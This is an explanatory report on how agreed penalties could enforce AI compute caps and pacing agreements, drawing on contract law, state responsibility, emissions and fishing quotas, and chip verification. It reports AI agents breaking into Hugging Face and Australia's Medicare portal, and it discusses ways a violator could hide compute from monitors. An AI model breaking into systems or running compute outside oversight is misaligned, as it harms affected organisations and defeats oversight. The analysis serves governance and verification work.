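# Agreed penalties for breach in AI compute and arms-control agreements

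## What an agreed penalty is, and where AI agreements stand

An agreed penalty is a burden that the parties to an agreement fix in advance for breaking it. Often the burden is a sum of money, as when a building contract requires the builder to pay a fixed amount for each week the work runs late. It need not be money, though, and could instead be a cut in what the violator may use the following year or the loss of a benefit under the agreement. Agreed penalties have long been common in commerce, but interest in using them for artificial intelligence is recent. It comes from proposals that AI companies, or the governments that host them, should limit how much computing power they use or how quickly they build more capable systems. A party that secretly exceeds such a limit while its rivals comply may gain a lead, and an agreed penalty is one way to make the violation not worthwhile.

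A party breaches an agreement when it fails to do what the agreement requires or does what the agreement forbids. A breach is easier to establish when the wording is precise. A developer that promised "robust" safeguards can argue for years about whether it kept its word, but it would have less room to argue if it had promised to stay under a numerical limit. The usual remedy in contract law is compensation, a payment meant to leave the injured party about as well off as if the other side had performed. If the contract doesn't set the amount, the injured party has to go to a court or an arbitrator after the breach and prove what it lost.

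Liquidated damages are a sum that the parties agree at the outset as compensation for the loss they expect a breach to cause, so the injured party doesn't have to prove its loss. A stipulated penalty is meant to deter, so it may exceed the loss. The same wording ("the party in breach shall pay $2bn") can create either one, depending on the reasoning behind the figure. The distinction has legal consequences because common-law courts have a penalty rule, under which they refuse to enforce certain excessive sums.

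Both differ from a statutory fine, which a legislature authorises, a regulator or court imposes, and a company owes whether or not it consented. The money normally goes to the state rather than to whoever was harmed. Damages in an ordinary lawsuit also don't require the defendant's prior consent. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports a class action against OpenAI over the July 2026 incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two sides had agreed on nothing beforehand, so if the plaintiffs win, a court will decide what OpenAI owes them. An agreed penalty binds only the parties that sign, so a party that dislikes the terms can stay out. But it can also bind a party that no statute reaches, such as a foreign company or another state.

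### Compute, and why proposals limit it

Many proposed limits concern compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Developers measure training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or multiplication. The totals are usually written in powers of ten, so 1e27 FLOP is a one followed by 27 zeros. A chip that performed 1e15 operations per second without pause would complete about 3.2e22 in a year, so reaching 1e27 in a year would take about 32,000 such chips. Real chips sit idle part of the time, so the actual number would be higher.

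Regulators began using compute because larger training runs had tended to produce more capable models, and because a training total can be written into law. The European Union's AI Act uses 1e25 FLOP as a trigger for legal coverage. A California bill, SB 1047, also defined frontier models (the most advanced ones) partly by compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that the legislature approved the bill and the governor vetoed it. These are thresholds rather than caps, so a developer may cross one but takes on duties by doing so. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using them only as a first filter: a large training total should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should help determine which precautions are appropriate.

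A compute cap is stricter because it limits how much compute a party may use in a period or for one model. The essay Keep the Future Human proposes a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network, and argues that a limit rivals can verify has to be as unambiguous as possible. It says that limiting the capabilities of unpredictable software worldwide looks nearly hopeless, while compute is much easier to control.

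There are good reasons to doubt that compute is a sufficient measure of danger. Recent developments have weakened the assumption that new capability comes mainly from ever larger runs of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. Developers can also manipulate the compute count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting everything a developer spends upstream of the final system, partly to close loopholes that involve distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Without such a rule, a laboratory could train a very large model, distil it into a smaller one, and report only the smaller model's training run.

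A penalty clause needs a clear definition of breach, and a compute limit provides a clearer one than most alternatives. An arbitrator with trustworthy records can see that 1.2e27 exceeds a limit of 1e27, and the parties can make the penalty grow with the overrun. A ban on systems that are "too capable" allows neither until the parties agree on a test.

### Three kinds of agreement

Agreements between AI companies include those known as pacing agreements, in which developers commit to slow or limit the development of more capable systems. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. A compute cap is only one possible way to do this. Two companies can in principle write a penalty into an ordinary contract and ask a court to enforce it, but only if the agreement itself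 is lawful, which is a serious condition for competitors.

Agreements between governments do not automatically have such a court to enforce them. A state answers to an international tribunal only where it has accepted the tribunal's authority, so a penalty clause between states needs its own system for deciding who broke the agreement. Some proposals design this system first. Keep the Future Human outlines an international agency that would receive reports of computation directly from the hardware and settle limits with the member governments, which would then take legal force in each country.

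The third kind of agreement is between a supplier of compute and its customer. A company that rents out chips in a data centre can meter what a customer uses and cut the customer off, so it has evidence and a sanction that a rival laboratory lacks. But it earns more when the customer uses more, and it may lose nothing when a customer exceeds a safety limit, so "compensation" is an odd word for whatever the customer would owe it. Governments already treat rented computing power as a point of control. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* mentions that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. The US government imposed that rule without the agreement of any Chinese party.

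### The position in December 2026

Much of the present discussion goes back to September, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In the first, embedded evaluators, each frontier company would give outside experts continuing, employee-like access so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. In the second, democratic coordination, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third, global coordination, would extend the effort to authoritarian governments as far as possible, taking into account how hard it is to verify their compliance. Amodei does not propose a halt to training, and he says a company can take the steps out of order.

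The evaluators are the only part of the plan that has moved beyond a proposal. Anthropic committed to them at once, without waiting for others. They are also the part a penalty clause would most need, because someone has to establish that a breach occurred. How much they can see is disputed. The blogger Zvi wrote in early December, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the laboratories have let evaluators in but have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property.

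In its analysis of pacing agreements, the law firm Holland & Knight describes several ways the companies could coordinate. They could agree to limits on training compute, on the structure of training runs and on the use of AI to improve AI. They could also set capability checkpoints, under which a model that shows a certain ability, such as breaking into software on its own at a given success rate, must pass specified safety tests before its developer goes further. The firm's main warning is that any such agreement between competitors may be an unlawful restriction of output under US antitrust law.

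At the end of November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, naming five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors), and pacing itself. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), a pacing law could either limit the compute that companies devote to new capabilities or forbid them to train and deploy models above a certain capability without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option. This is consistent with his September essay, in which he considered compute limits easier to circumvent than assessments of how models behave, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* If Congress adopted either version, it would set the sanction for a breach itself,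 rather than the companies agreeing on one among themselves.

Anthropic also made some unilateral promises. It put off pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable successors. The legal waiting period that Amodei suggests would start at roughly 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly lost for words. A promise of this sort has no counterparty, so if Anthropic cut the wait to ten days, OpenAI would have no claim against it. OpenAI's leaders responded the same day by proposing limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass humans, to be raised as safety methods improve. UA.News observes that OpenAI's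 leaders do not specify what would happen to a company that violated the limits.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September comes closer to an ordinary agreement, because President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all signed the same document. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the other three layers. The accord contains no penalty. Trump described it as "morally binding". Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*,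 writes that it carries no legal weight, and Duball writes that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. It would also be hard to attach a penalty to these terms, because they require controls to be "robust" but give no measure of robustness.

The accord now has deadlines. Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the terms of the White House statement that followed. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim to have" the board committee meet to review compliance. The deadlines supply part of what a penalty clause would need, because a missed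 date is a much clearer breach than a weak safeguard. But CNA's account mentions no consequence for missing one, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, still calls the accord nonbinding.

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States announced a US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) points out that neither includes verification or enforcement and that they do not amount to arms control. It classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps rivals take to try to reduce the danger of misunderstanding. Such measures can be useful, but they are easy to drop. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing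 information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building measure.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Unlike the September dialogue, this is a rule of conduct, but the Straits Times' report of his remarks mentions no way to check compliance and no consequence for breaking the rule.

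### Two laboratories and a cap

No existing AI agreement of this prominence has a penalty clause to examine, so the example here is invented. Suppose two laboratories each agree to cap their compute at 1e27 FLOP a year and renew the agreement annually. If both comply, each gains $5bn a year. If both abandon the cap and race, each gains only $2bn, because they spend heavily and neither gets ahead. If only one breaks the cap, exceeding it by 2e26 FLOP (a fifth of its allowance), it gains $8bn and the other gains $3bn. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real company.

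| | Laboratory B complies | Laboratory B breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A complies | A $5bn, B $5bn | A $3bn, B $8bn |
| Laboratory A breaks the cap | A $8bn, B $3bn | A $2bn, B $2bn |

A laboratory that breaches alone gains $3bn ($8bn instead of $5bn), while the other laboratory loses $2bn ($3bn instead of $5bn).

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the real companies' position as a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be safer if they slowed together but any one that slows alone risks defeat. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The invented figures differ because a laboratory whose rival has already broken the cap earns $3bn by staying within it and only $2bn by joining the race. Game theorists call this chicken. A laboratory is most tempted to break the cap when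 it trusts its rival to comply, and one that races in reply to a breach gives up $1bn a year to cost the violator $6bn.

The figures also show why the purpose of an agreed sum matters. If the violator always gets caught and owes liquidated damages equal to the other laboratory's loss, it pays $2bn out of a $3bn gain and is still $1bn better off than if it had complied. The other laboratory is compensated and back at $5bn. Lawyers and economists call it efficient breach when a party breaks an agreement because paying for the breach costs less than keeping the promise. Counting only the two laboratories, the breach looks sensible, since together they take $11bn that year instead of $10bn. But the table leaves out the effect on anyone outside the two companies who bears the risk that the cap was meant to reduce.

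## Deciding what a payment can put right

The $2bn payment fully compensates laboratory B only because losses in the invented example are measured solely in dollars. In a real breach, laboratory A would also gain a trained model, a few months' lead and a good deal of technical knowledge. The parties need to know which of the resulting losses money can repair before they argue about how much to ask for.

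### The standard of full reparation

Trans-Lex's *Robinson v. Harman* reproduces the 1848 law report of the classic English case on compensation for breach of contract, a dispute over a house in Croydon. Harman agreed to let the house to Robinson for 21 years at £110 a year. He told Robinson's solicitor that he owned it outright, but his father had left it to trustees, who were to pay Harman half the rent during his lifetime. Harman paid £25 into court, which more than covered Robinson's legal bill. The jury gave Robinson another £200 for the loss of his bargain, because the house was worth considerably more than the agreed rent. The court let the verdict stand. Baron Parke, one of the judges, held that damages should put the injured party, "so far as money can do it", in the position he would have been in if the contract had been performed.

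Lawyers call this the expectation measure. It is fairly easy to apply to a house, because there are rents for other houses to compare. For a compute breach, Parke's qualification about what money can do matters more than the rule.

The standard for reparation between states comes from a 1928 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. In 1922 Poland had taken over a nitrate works at Chorzów, in Upper Silesia, from two German companies, in breach of a convention with Germany. The judgment, reproduced by WorldCourts, requires reparation to wipe out "all the consequences of the illegal act" as far as possible. The wrongdoer should return what it took. If it can't, it should pay what the thing would now be worth, plus damages for any remaining loss.

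The Court refused to limit compensation to the factory's value on the day of the seizure plus interest. A government pays that much for a lawful expropriation, so under that limit Poland would have paid no more for seizing the factory unlawfully. Similarly, setting the penalty for exceeding a compute cap at roughly the price of a permit would encourage efficient breach, in which a party breaks an agreement because it gains more than it has to pay.

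The Court ordered an expert enquiry to find the right sum. Among other things, it asked what the works would have been worth in 1928 if it had developed in step with similar plants that one of the companies ran, such as the one at Piesteritz. Valuing an injured laboratory's loss this way would require a comparable developer that the breach had not affected, and there may not be one because so few companies are at the frontier.

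Other parts of the judgment are discouraging for a laboratory whose rival has cheated. Germany argued that the new operators might have learned one company's processes and could now compete with it. The Court found this loss insufficiently proved, contingent and indeterminate. It found the same of the company's reduced scope to experiment, perfect its processes and make discoveries. These are close to the losses that would matter most after a compute breach, and the Court awarded nothing for them in the leading case on full reparation. Germany also asked for a ban on certain exports from the factory or, failing that, on its operation. The Court refused both, partly because full compensation would already cover the factory's future prospects. The Court never fixed a sum because the two governments settled. Its President then ended the expert enquiry, according to the order reproduced by WorldCourts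 (1929).

The modern rules keep the same order of preference. Article 31 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) obliges a state to make full reparation for any injury, material or moral. According to the official commentary, in the copy on the website of ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, restitution comes first unless it is materially impossible or would burden the wrongdoer out of all proportion to the benefit. Legal or practical difficulty is no excuse. Compensation covers what restitution does not make good, but only if a tribunal can assess the damage in money and the damage is not indirect or remote. An agreed penalty avoids the problem of valuation, because the parties can set a figure for a loss no tribunal could value, but paying it doesn't restore what was lost.

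### What a compute breach takes away

| Loss | Does money restore it? | Does a remedy in kind restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | Mostly | Rarely needed |
| Lost lead time | Hardly | Partly, if the violator pauses while others continue |
| Knowledge from the forbidden run | No, though the parties can price it | No, though sharing it puts rivals level |
| Trained model weights | No, though the parties can price them | Yes, if no copy or derived model survives |
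| Shifted military balance | No | Partly, if the violator can still withdraw the capability |
| Risk to people outside the agreement | No | Only for the future |

If A's oversized model takes some of B's customers, B loses money, and a payment can repair that loss. Unless the parties have agreed liquidated damages, the amount is hard to prove. Someone has to estimate what B would have sold against the smaller model that A was entitled to train, in a market where both companies keep releasing new models.

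Lost lead time is harder to put right with a payment. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China in raw capabilities at about four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. On those estimates, a breach that gains three months gains a large part of the lead. B can't recover those months by buying chips, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and B is also under the cap, so it could not lawfully use the extra capacity. The agreement could raise B's allowance to let it catch up, but that would increase total training, which the cap is meant to prevent. Holding A back for the same period avoids that increase.

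A developer also learns things from a large training run that it keeps even if the model is deleted, such as which design choices keep working at greater scale, which settings make training unstable, and which data were worth having. Its engineers can't unlearn any of this, so restitution is impossible, but the developer could pay for what it learned. In the Chorzów Factory case, Germany proposed to value one company's contribution by the licence terms it could have obtained from a third party, and two laboratories could agree on a similar fee. Alternatively, the laboratory that broke the cap could give its records to the other. The competitors would then be level again, but two laboratories instead of one would know how to build what the cap was meant to delay.

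The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. They are computer files, so deleting every copy restores the earlier position as far as the model itself goes.

A shift in the military balance has no market price. If a state uses a forbidden model to find weaknesses in a rival's networks, the rival is less secure, but a tribunal that can award compensation only for financially assessable damage can do little about that. Withdrawing the model only partly helps, because the state keeps its list of weaknesses. By then the rival may also have started a forbidden run of its own. Governments turn down money over much smaller matters, as the United States did when Canada offered a payment for breaching the two countries' softwood lumber agreement.

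People outside the agreement are in the worst position. In the example, the two laboratories together gain $1bn from the breach. Suppose the larger run adds a one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion (both numbers are invented). The expected cost to everyone else is then $10bn, ten times the laboratories' joint gain, and a payment from A to B neither reduces that risk nor compensates the people who bear it. Victims of a limited harm could at least claim compensation. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that many experts see around a 10% chance that future AI advances cause human extinction. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate. Only stopping or removing the dangerous system would help, and outsiders would still have borne the risk until then.

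### Deleting the model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models in some settlements over data they collected or used improperly. Its 2021 order required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete the pictures of users who had deactivated their accounts, face data derived without users' express consent, and the face recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5m and destroy any algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent. The FTC's 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, required it to delete images and the algorithms built on them, and banned it for five years from using face recognition for surveillance.

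This remedy fits a privacy violation fairly well, because the company must give up what it made from pictures it should not have used. But Everalbum went on selling face recognition under the name Paravision, since it still knew how to build such models and needed only pictures it could lawfully use.

Deletion leaves behind a bigger share of the gain after a compute breach. Suppose half of A's 1.2e27 FLOP went into experiments that led nowhere. After deleting everything, A could repeat only the useful half, using 6e26 FLOP, which is comfortably inside its cap, and have much the same model again within months. A would still know which experiments to skip, while B would have to find that out through its own failed experiments.

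Deletion is also hard to verify. Weights fit on ordinary storage drives, and if A has published them, anyone could have a copy. A smaller model distilled from the forbidden one retains some of its abilities, as does a later model trained on text that the forbidden one produced. The FTC's orders cover both the data and models derived from it, and a clause for AI developers should likewise name derived models and generated training data.

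### Taking away computing power

The parties can also restrict how A uses its hardware. At a steady 1e27 FLOP a year, A would take 73 days to perform the 2e26 FLOP of its overrun, so pausing its training for 73 days would remove the same amount of computing. A would also lose time, which B cannot buy with money. The AI Futures Project suggests that a government could enforce a halt by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would let A keep its revenue while its training stopped. The group admits that a company could still generate training data before the halt and save it for later, and that its staff could go on making models cheaper to run.

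Surrendering chips sets a violator back for longer than a pause does, but a rich violator can buy more unless the agreement also limits purchases. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, so a year later A could replace the lost capacity for about a third less than it first paid. Enforcing a surrender also requires knowing where the chips are. Scher and colleagues would ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents (a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip; 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Under such a rule, inspectors would already be on site when a party had to give up hardware.

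Revoking a compute licence could be quicker still. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips with built-in FLOP ceilings and offline licensing, under which a chip needs a valid licence to keep working. An authority could then stop a cluster by declining to renew its chips' licences. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the paper's mechanisms are not ready to deploy, particularly those that require hardware changes. Until they are, revocation means withdrawing a government permit or closing a customer's account with a cloud provider, and neither prevents a laboratory from secretly running chips it owns.

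### Payback in pollution and fishing

Compute payback deducts the overrun, often multiplied, from the violator's later compute allowance. Payback has also been used in other fields.

The US Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, caps sulphur dioxide from power plants and requires each plant to hold one allowance for every ton it emits. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulation *40 CFR Part 77* (2015), the owner of a plant with too few allowances must pay $2,000 for each excess ton, adjusted for inflation since 1990, without waiting for a demand. The EPA also deducts one allowance from the plant's account for each excess ton, normally at once but later if that would interfere with the electricity supply. If the account is empty, the agency takes allowances as they come in. EPA's *Acid Rain Program Annual Reconciliation Fact Sheet* gives the 2006 rate as $3,152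 per ton, so a plant with 1,000 excess tons that year would have owed $3.152m and 1,000 allowances. The money goes to the US Treasury. Under the statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 7651j*, paying it does not reduce any other liability for the same violation.

EPA's *Acid Rain Program 1995–2005* (2015) claims nearly 100 percent compliance, and according to EPA's *Progress Report* every facility held enough allowances in 2022. The agency is describing its own programme, but it measures emissions closely, and it credits the compliance partly to rigorous monitoring and allowance tracking. It probably also helped that a plant running short could buy allowances from another plant before the deadline, usually for much less than the fine, and that no plant could withdraw from an Act of Congress.

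Under compliance rules adopted in 2005 for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a country that exceeded its emissions allowance for 2008 to 2012 would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every excess tonne. It would also have to submit a plan for getting back into compliance, and it could no longer sell allowances. The extra 0.3 resembles interest, at about 5.4% a year over five years. But governments still had to negotiate the next allowance, which weakened the penalty. A country that expected a deduction could hold out for a larger allowance or decline to take one at all. It could also withdraw from the protocol.

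Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they were far above that. In December 2011 it gave notice of withdrawal, which took effect a year later, about two weeks before the commitment period ended. Peter Kent, the environment minister, estimated that meeting the target would cost around C$14bn. Canada took no allowance for the next period, so the penalty of 1.3 tonnes for each excess tonne could not be deducted.

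The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) divides the permitted catch among its member governments. Under rules adopted in 1996 for bluefin tuna and North Atlantic swordfish, a member that exceeds its quota loses the same amount from a later quota. If it overfishes in two consecutive periods, the commission can recommend a reduction of at least 125% of the excess and, if necessary, restrictions on trade. But members report their own catches. ICCAT's scientists estimated that in 2007 boats took about 61,000 tonnes of bluefin from the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean, roughly twice the legal limit of 29,500, and much of the excess never appeared in official reports. Deductions from later quotas can't make up for a catch that nobody declares, just as deductions from a compute allowance couldn't make up for a training run on chips the verifier doesn't know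 about.

### How large the multiplier should be

Suppose next year's cap is five times larger, at 5e27 FLOP. If A repays its overrun of 2e26 one for one, it gives up only 4% of its new allowance, although the overrun was 20% of the old one. To give up 20% of the new allowance, it has to repay 1e27, which is five times the overrun. So the multiplier that keeps the burden equal is next year's cap divided by this year's. If the cap keeps growing at that rate and A repays after two years, the multiplier becomes 25. Kyoto's multiplier of 1.3 would take 5.2% of next year's allowance, and ICCAT's rate of 125% would take 5%.

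The factor of five comes from the recent trend. In its update of 5 November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and a summary of its findings gives a 90% interval of four to six. These figures describe single training runs. According to the same update, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of only 2.5 a year, and a cap on everything a laboratory computes might follow that rate more closely.

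| Next year's cap compared with this year's | Share of it that repaying 2e26 takes | Multiplier for an equal 20% burden |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 20% | 1 |
| 2.5 times | 8% | 2.5 |
| 4 times | 5% | 4 |
| 5 times | 4% | 5 |
| 6 times | 3.3% | 6 |

The trend may also change. Part of the growth has come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months by around 2027, after which longer runs stop making economic sense. Growth could then slow, unless developers compensate with more chips. An agreement meant to slow development may not let the cap grow at all. With a fixed multiplier of five, A would then lose its entire allowance for the next year for a 20% overrun. The clause should therefore use the ratio between the two caps instead of a fixed number.

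Better algorithms complicate the comparison because developers get more capability from the same compute each year, as Scher and colleagues and Al Ramiah and colleagues both point out. If methods become twice as efficient, the 2e26 FLOP that A gives up next year could have done the work of 4e26 today. Measured by absolute capability, one-for-one repayment then already takes back more than A gained. But B's compute has also become twice as productive, and a fifth of the allowance is still a fifth of what a compliant rival may use. In a race, capability relative to rivals seems the better measure.

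Canada's exit suggests that the multiplier also has an upper limit, since A can decline the annual renewal instead of repaying. Assume that next year's gains match this year's and that A's gain falls in proportion to its allowance. With a 20% deduction, A makes $4bn by staying, against $2bn if the agreement lapses and both race, so it stays. With a 60% deduction, it makes $2bn either way. If the cap is five times larger, a 60% deduction corresponds to a multiplier of 15, and a higher multiplier gives A a reason to leave.

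### Payback after the lead is gone

Even an equal payback comes late. Suppose A finishes the forbidden run at the end of March, the verifier proves the breach in October, and the deduction begins in January. A has then had the model for nine months, longer than the AI Futures Project's estimate of America's entire lead over China. It has sold access to the model and used it to write code and generate data for a successor. If the model's help makes A's remaining compute 25% more productive, A can do as much with 80% of its allowance as it could previously do with all of it, so a 20% deduction does not slow its progress.

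A knows about the deduction before it decides to cheat, so a late penalty can still deter A if it expects to need next year's allowance. But a laboratory that thinks this year's model will settle the race has little reason to care about next year's allowance, however large the multiplier is.

Drafters can shorten the delay by setting a monthly cap and deducting from the month after the breach is proved, or by letting the verifier stop a cluster while it investigates. They can also forbid A to use the model, or anything derived from it, until A has repaid. The ban would protect B most, since A could not build on its lead in the meantime, but the verifier would need to see what A runs on its own machines.

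## Defining the breach and proving it

In the example so far, everyone knows that laboratory A ran 1.2e27 FLOP against a cap of 1e27. A real dispute would more likely begin with a rumour or an odd meter reading. Before A owes anything, someone has to notice the event and trace it to A, the accuser has to show that what A did broke the rule, and a body with authority over both sides has to make a finding. If any of these steps fails, A owes nothing, however large the agreed penalty.

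### What OpenAI did not know

An incident in Australia shows how long the first step can take even when the responsible party holds all the evidence. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament by the government. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at a public tip-off address. Staff first saw the message a day and a half later, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

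OpenAI had the records throughout, but nobody was checking them for these breaches. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company began reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity only after its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The review covered billions of runs. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company explained the further four weeks between discovery and notice by saying it was "validating and investigating the facts".

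The account of those facts also changed. In its September email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online, which relays that statement at length, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

It was also unclear which of the agents' actions were violations. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026) quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, as saying that the agent had used three other government sites as a member of the public might, so only the Medicare access was unauthorised. Yet OpenAI said that agents had also queried a Victorian health agency with an access key they had found exposed, and that it was unclear how much of that information should have been accessible. Marles also left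 open what unauthorised access means in law when nobody intended it. A compute agreement can settle this in advance by making each developer responsible for what its systems do, even if nobody intended it.

A laboratory should notice that it has exceeded a compute cap sooner than OpenAI noticed the break-in, because counting the operations on its own chips is easier than reading billions of transcripts. But the count may omit jobs that an agent started by itself on machines nobody thought to include.

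### How a compute case can fail

A training run on chips that the verifier doesn't know about leaves nothing in the official records. In *How to Catch a GPU* (a GPU is the type of chip that runs most AI systems), Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide hardware control into three tasks: stopping violations in monitored facilities, steering newly made chips into those facilities, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less compute.

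Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because the cooling equipment is conspicuously large for the building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single study of public imagery, and that intelligence agencies may do better. However, they would not rule out that an owner could hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

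A's overrun is near the limit of what can be detected. An H100 performs roughly 1e15 operations a second, and a laboratory might use 40% of that capacity productively. At that rate, A would need about 16,000 chips running for a year to perform an extra 2e26 FLOP. That many chips in one building would probably attract attention, but the same number spread across several smaller sites might not. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that developers will be able to split a run across sites with little loss of efficiency, and concludes that the rules would have to cover small data centres too. It presents this as a deliberately pessimistic assumption, not a forecast.

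Sales records can supply part of what satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which it traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They think further work could trace all but around a million of the rest. If each of those million chips matched an H100, together they could perform about 1.3e28 FLOP a year at 40% use, or 13 times A's cap. The chips probably have many owners, so no single violator would have nearly that much compute, but the records alone can't rule out a breach the size of A's.

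Rented compute makes it harder to identify the violator. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) separates three checks: whether the chips are where they should be, whether the organisations that acquire or access them are legitimate, and whether anyone uses them for a prohibited purpose. A rented cluster can pass the first two and fail the third. Suppose A's overrun happened in a cloud provider's data centre, on an account that a reseller had opened. Without lying, the provider could say that it cannot see what customers run, A could blame one of its own customers, and the reseller could produce only an invoice.

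The agreement can prevent much of this by assigning every operation to whoever directs the run, and by requiring the provider to keep the customer's identity and usage records. If the records are missing, the provider pays. Attribution should still be easier than for cyber attacks, because a large cluster has a physical address and an electricity bill. Harack and colleagues describe cyber attacks as common partly because victims often cannot tell who attacked them.

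Even when the parties agree on whose chips were used, they may disagree about how much computing the chips did. A laboratory with 75,000 chips of the kind just described would perform about 2.4e27 FLOP a year if it ran them without pause at full speed. It would comply at 40% of that capacity (9.6e26 FLOP) but be in breach at 45% (1.08e27 FLOP). A verifier who has only a power meter and a chip count might assume 50%, estimate 1.2e27 FLOP, and accuse a compliant laboratory of the same overrun that A committed.

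*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that a verifier who assumes high efficiency leaves less room to hide computing, but an honest developer may then be unable to account for all the operations it supposedly performed. The paper suggests estimating the best efficiency that developers achieve in practice and helping the developer reach it. The parties could also write an error margin into the clause, although a 10% margin in effect raises the cap to 1.1e27.

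Capping the number of chips avoids the argument about efficiency. Baker and colleagues note that to verify a cap on ownership, the verifier needs only a declaration of what a party owns and a way to check for undeclared clusters. But a ceiling low enough to make a breach impossible would also deny A more than half of the compute the agreement allows. Running without pause, 32,000 chips could just reach A's cap, but at a realistic 40% efficiency they would perform only 4e26 FLOP. Rented chips would also have to count toward the ceiling.

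A laboratory can also make progress without breaking the cap. If better methods let A train an equally capable model with half the compute, A stays within 1e27 and B has no claim, even though A now has the dangerous capability that the cap was meant to delay. The parties can lower the limit each year, but this makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 1e24 FLOP, a thousandth of A's cap. About 80 H100s could complete a run of that size in a year, and they would fit in the shipping container.

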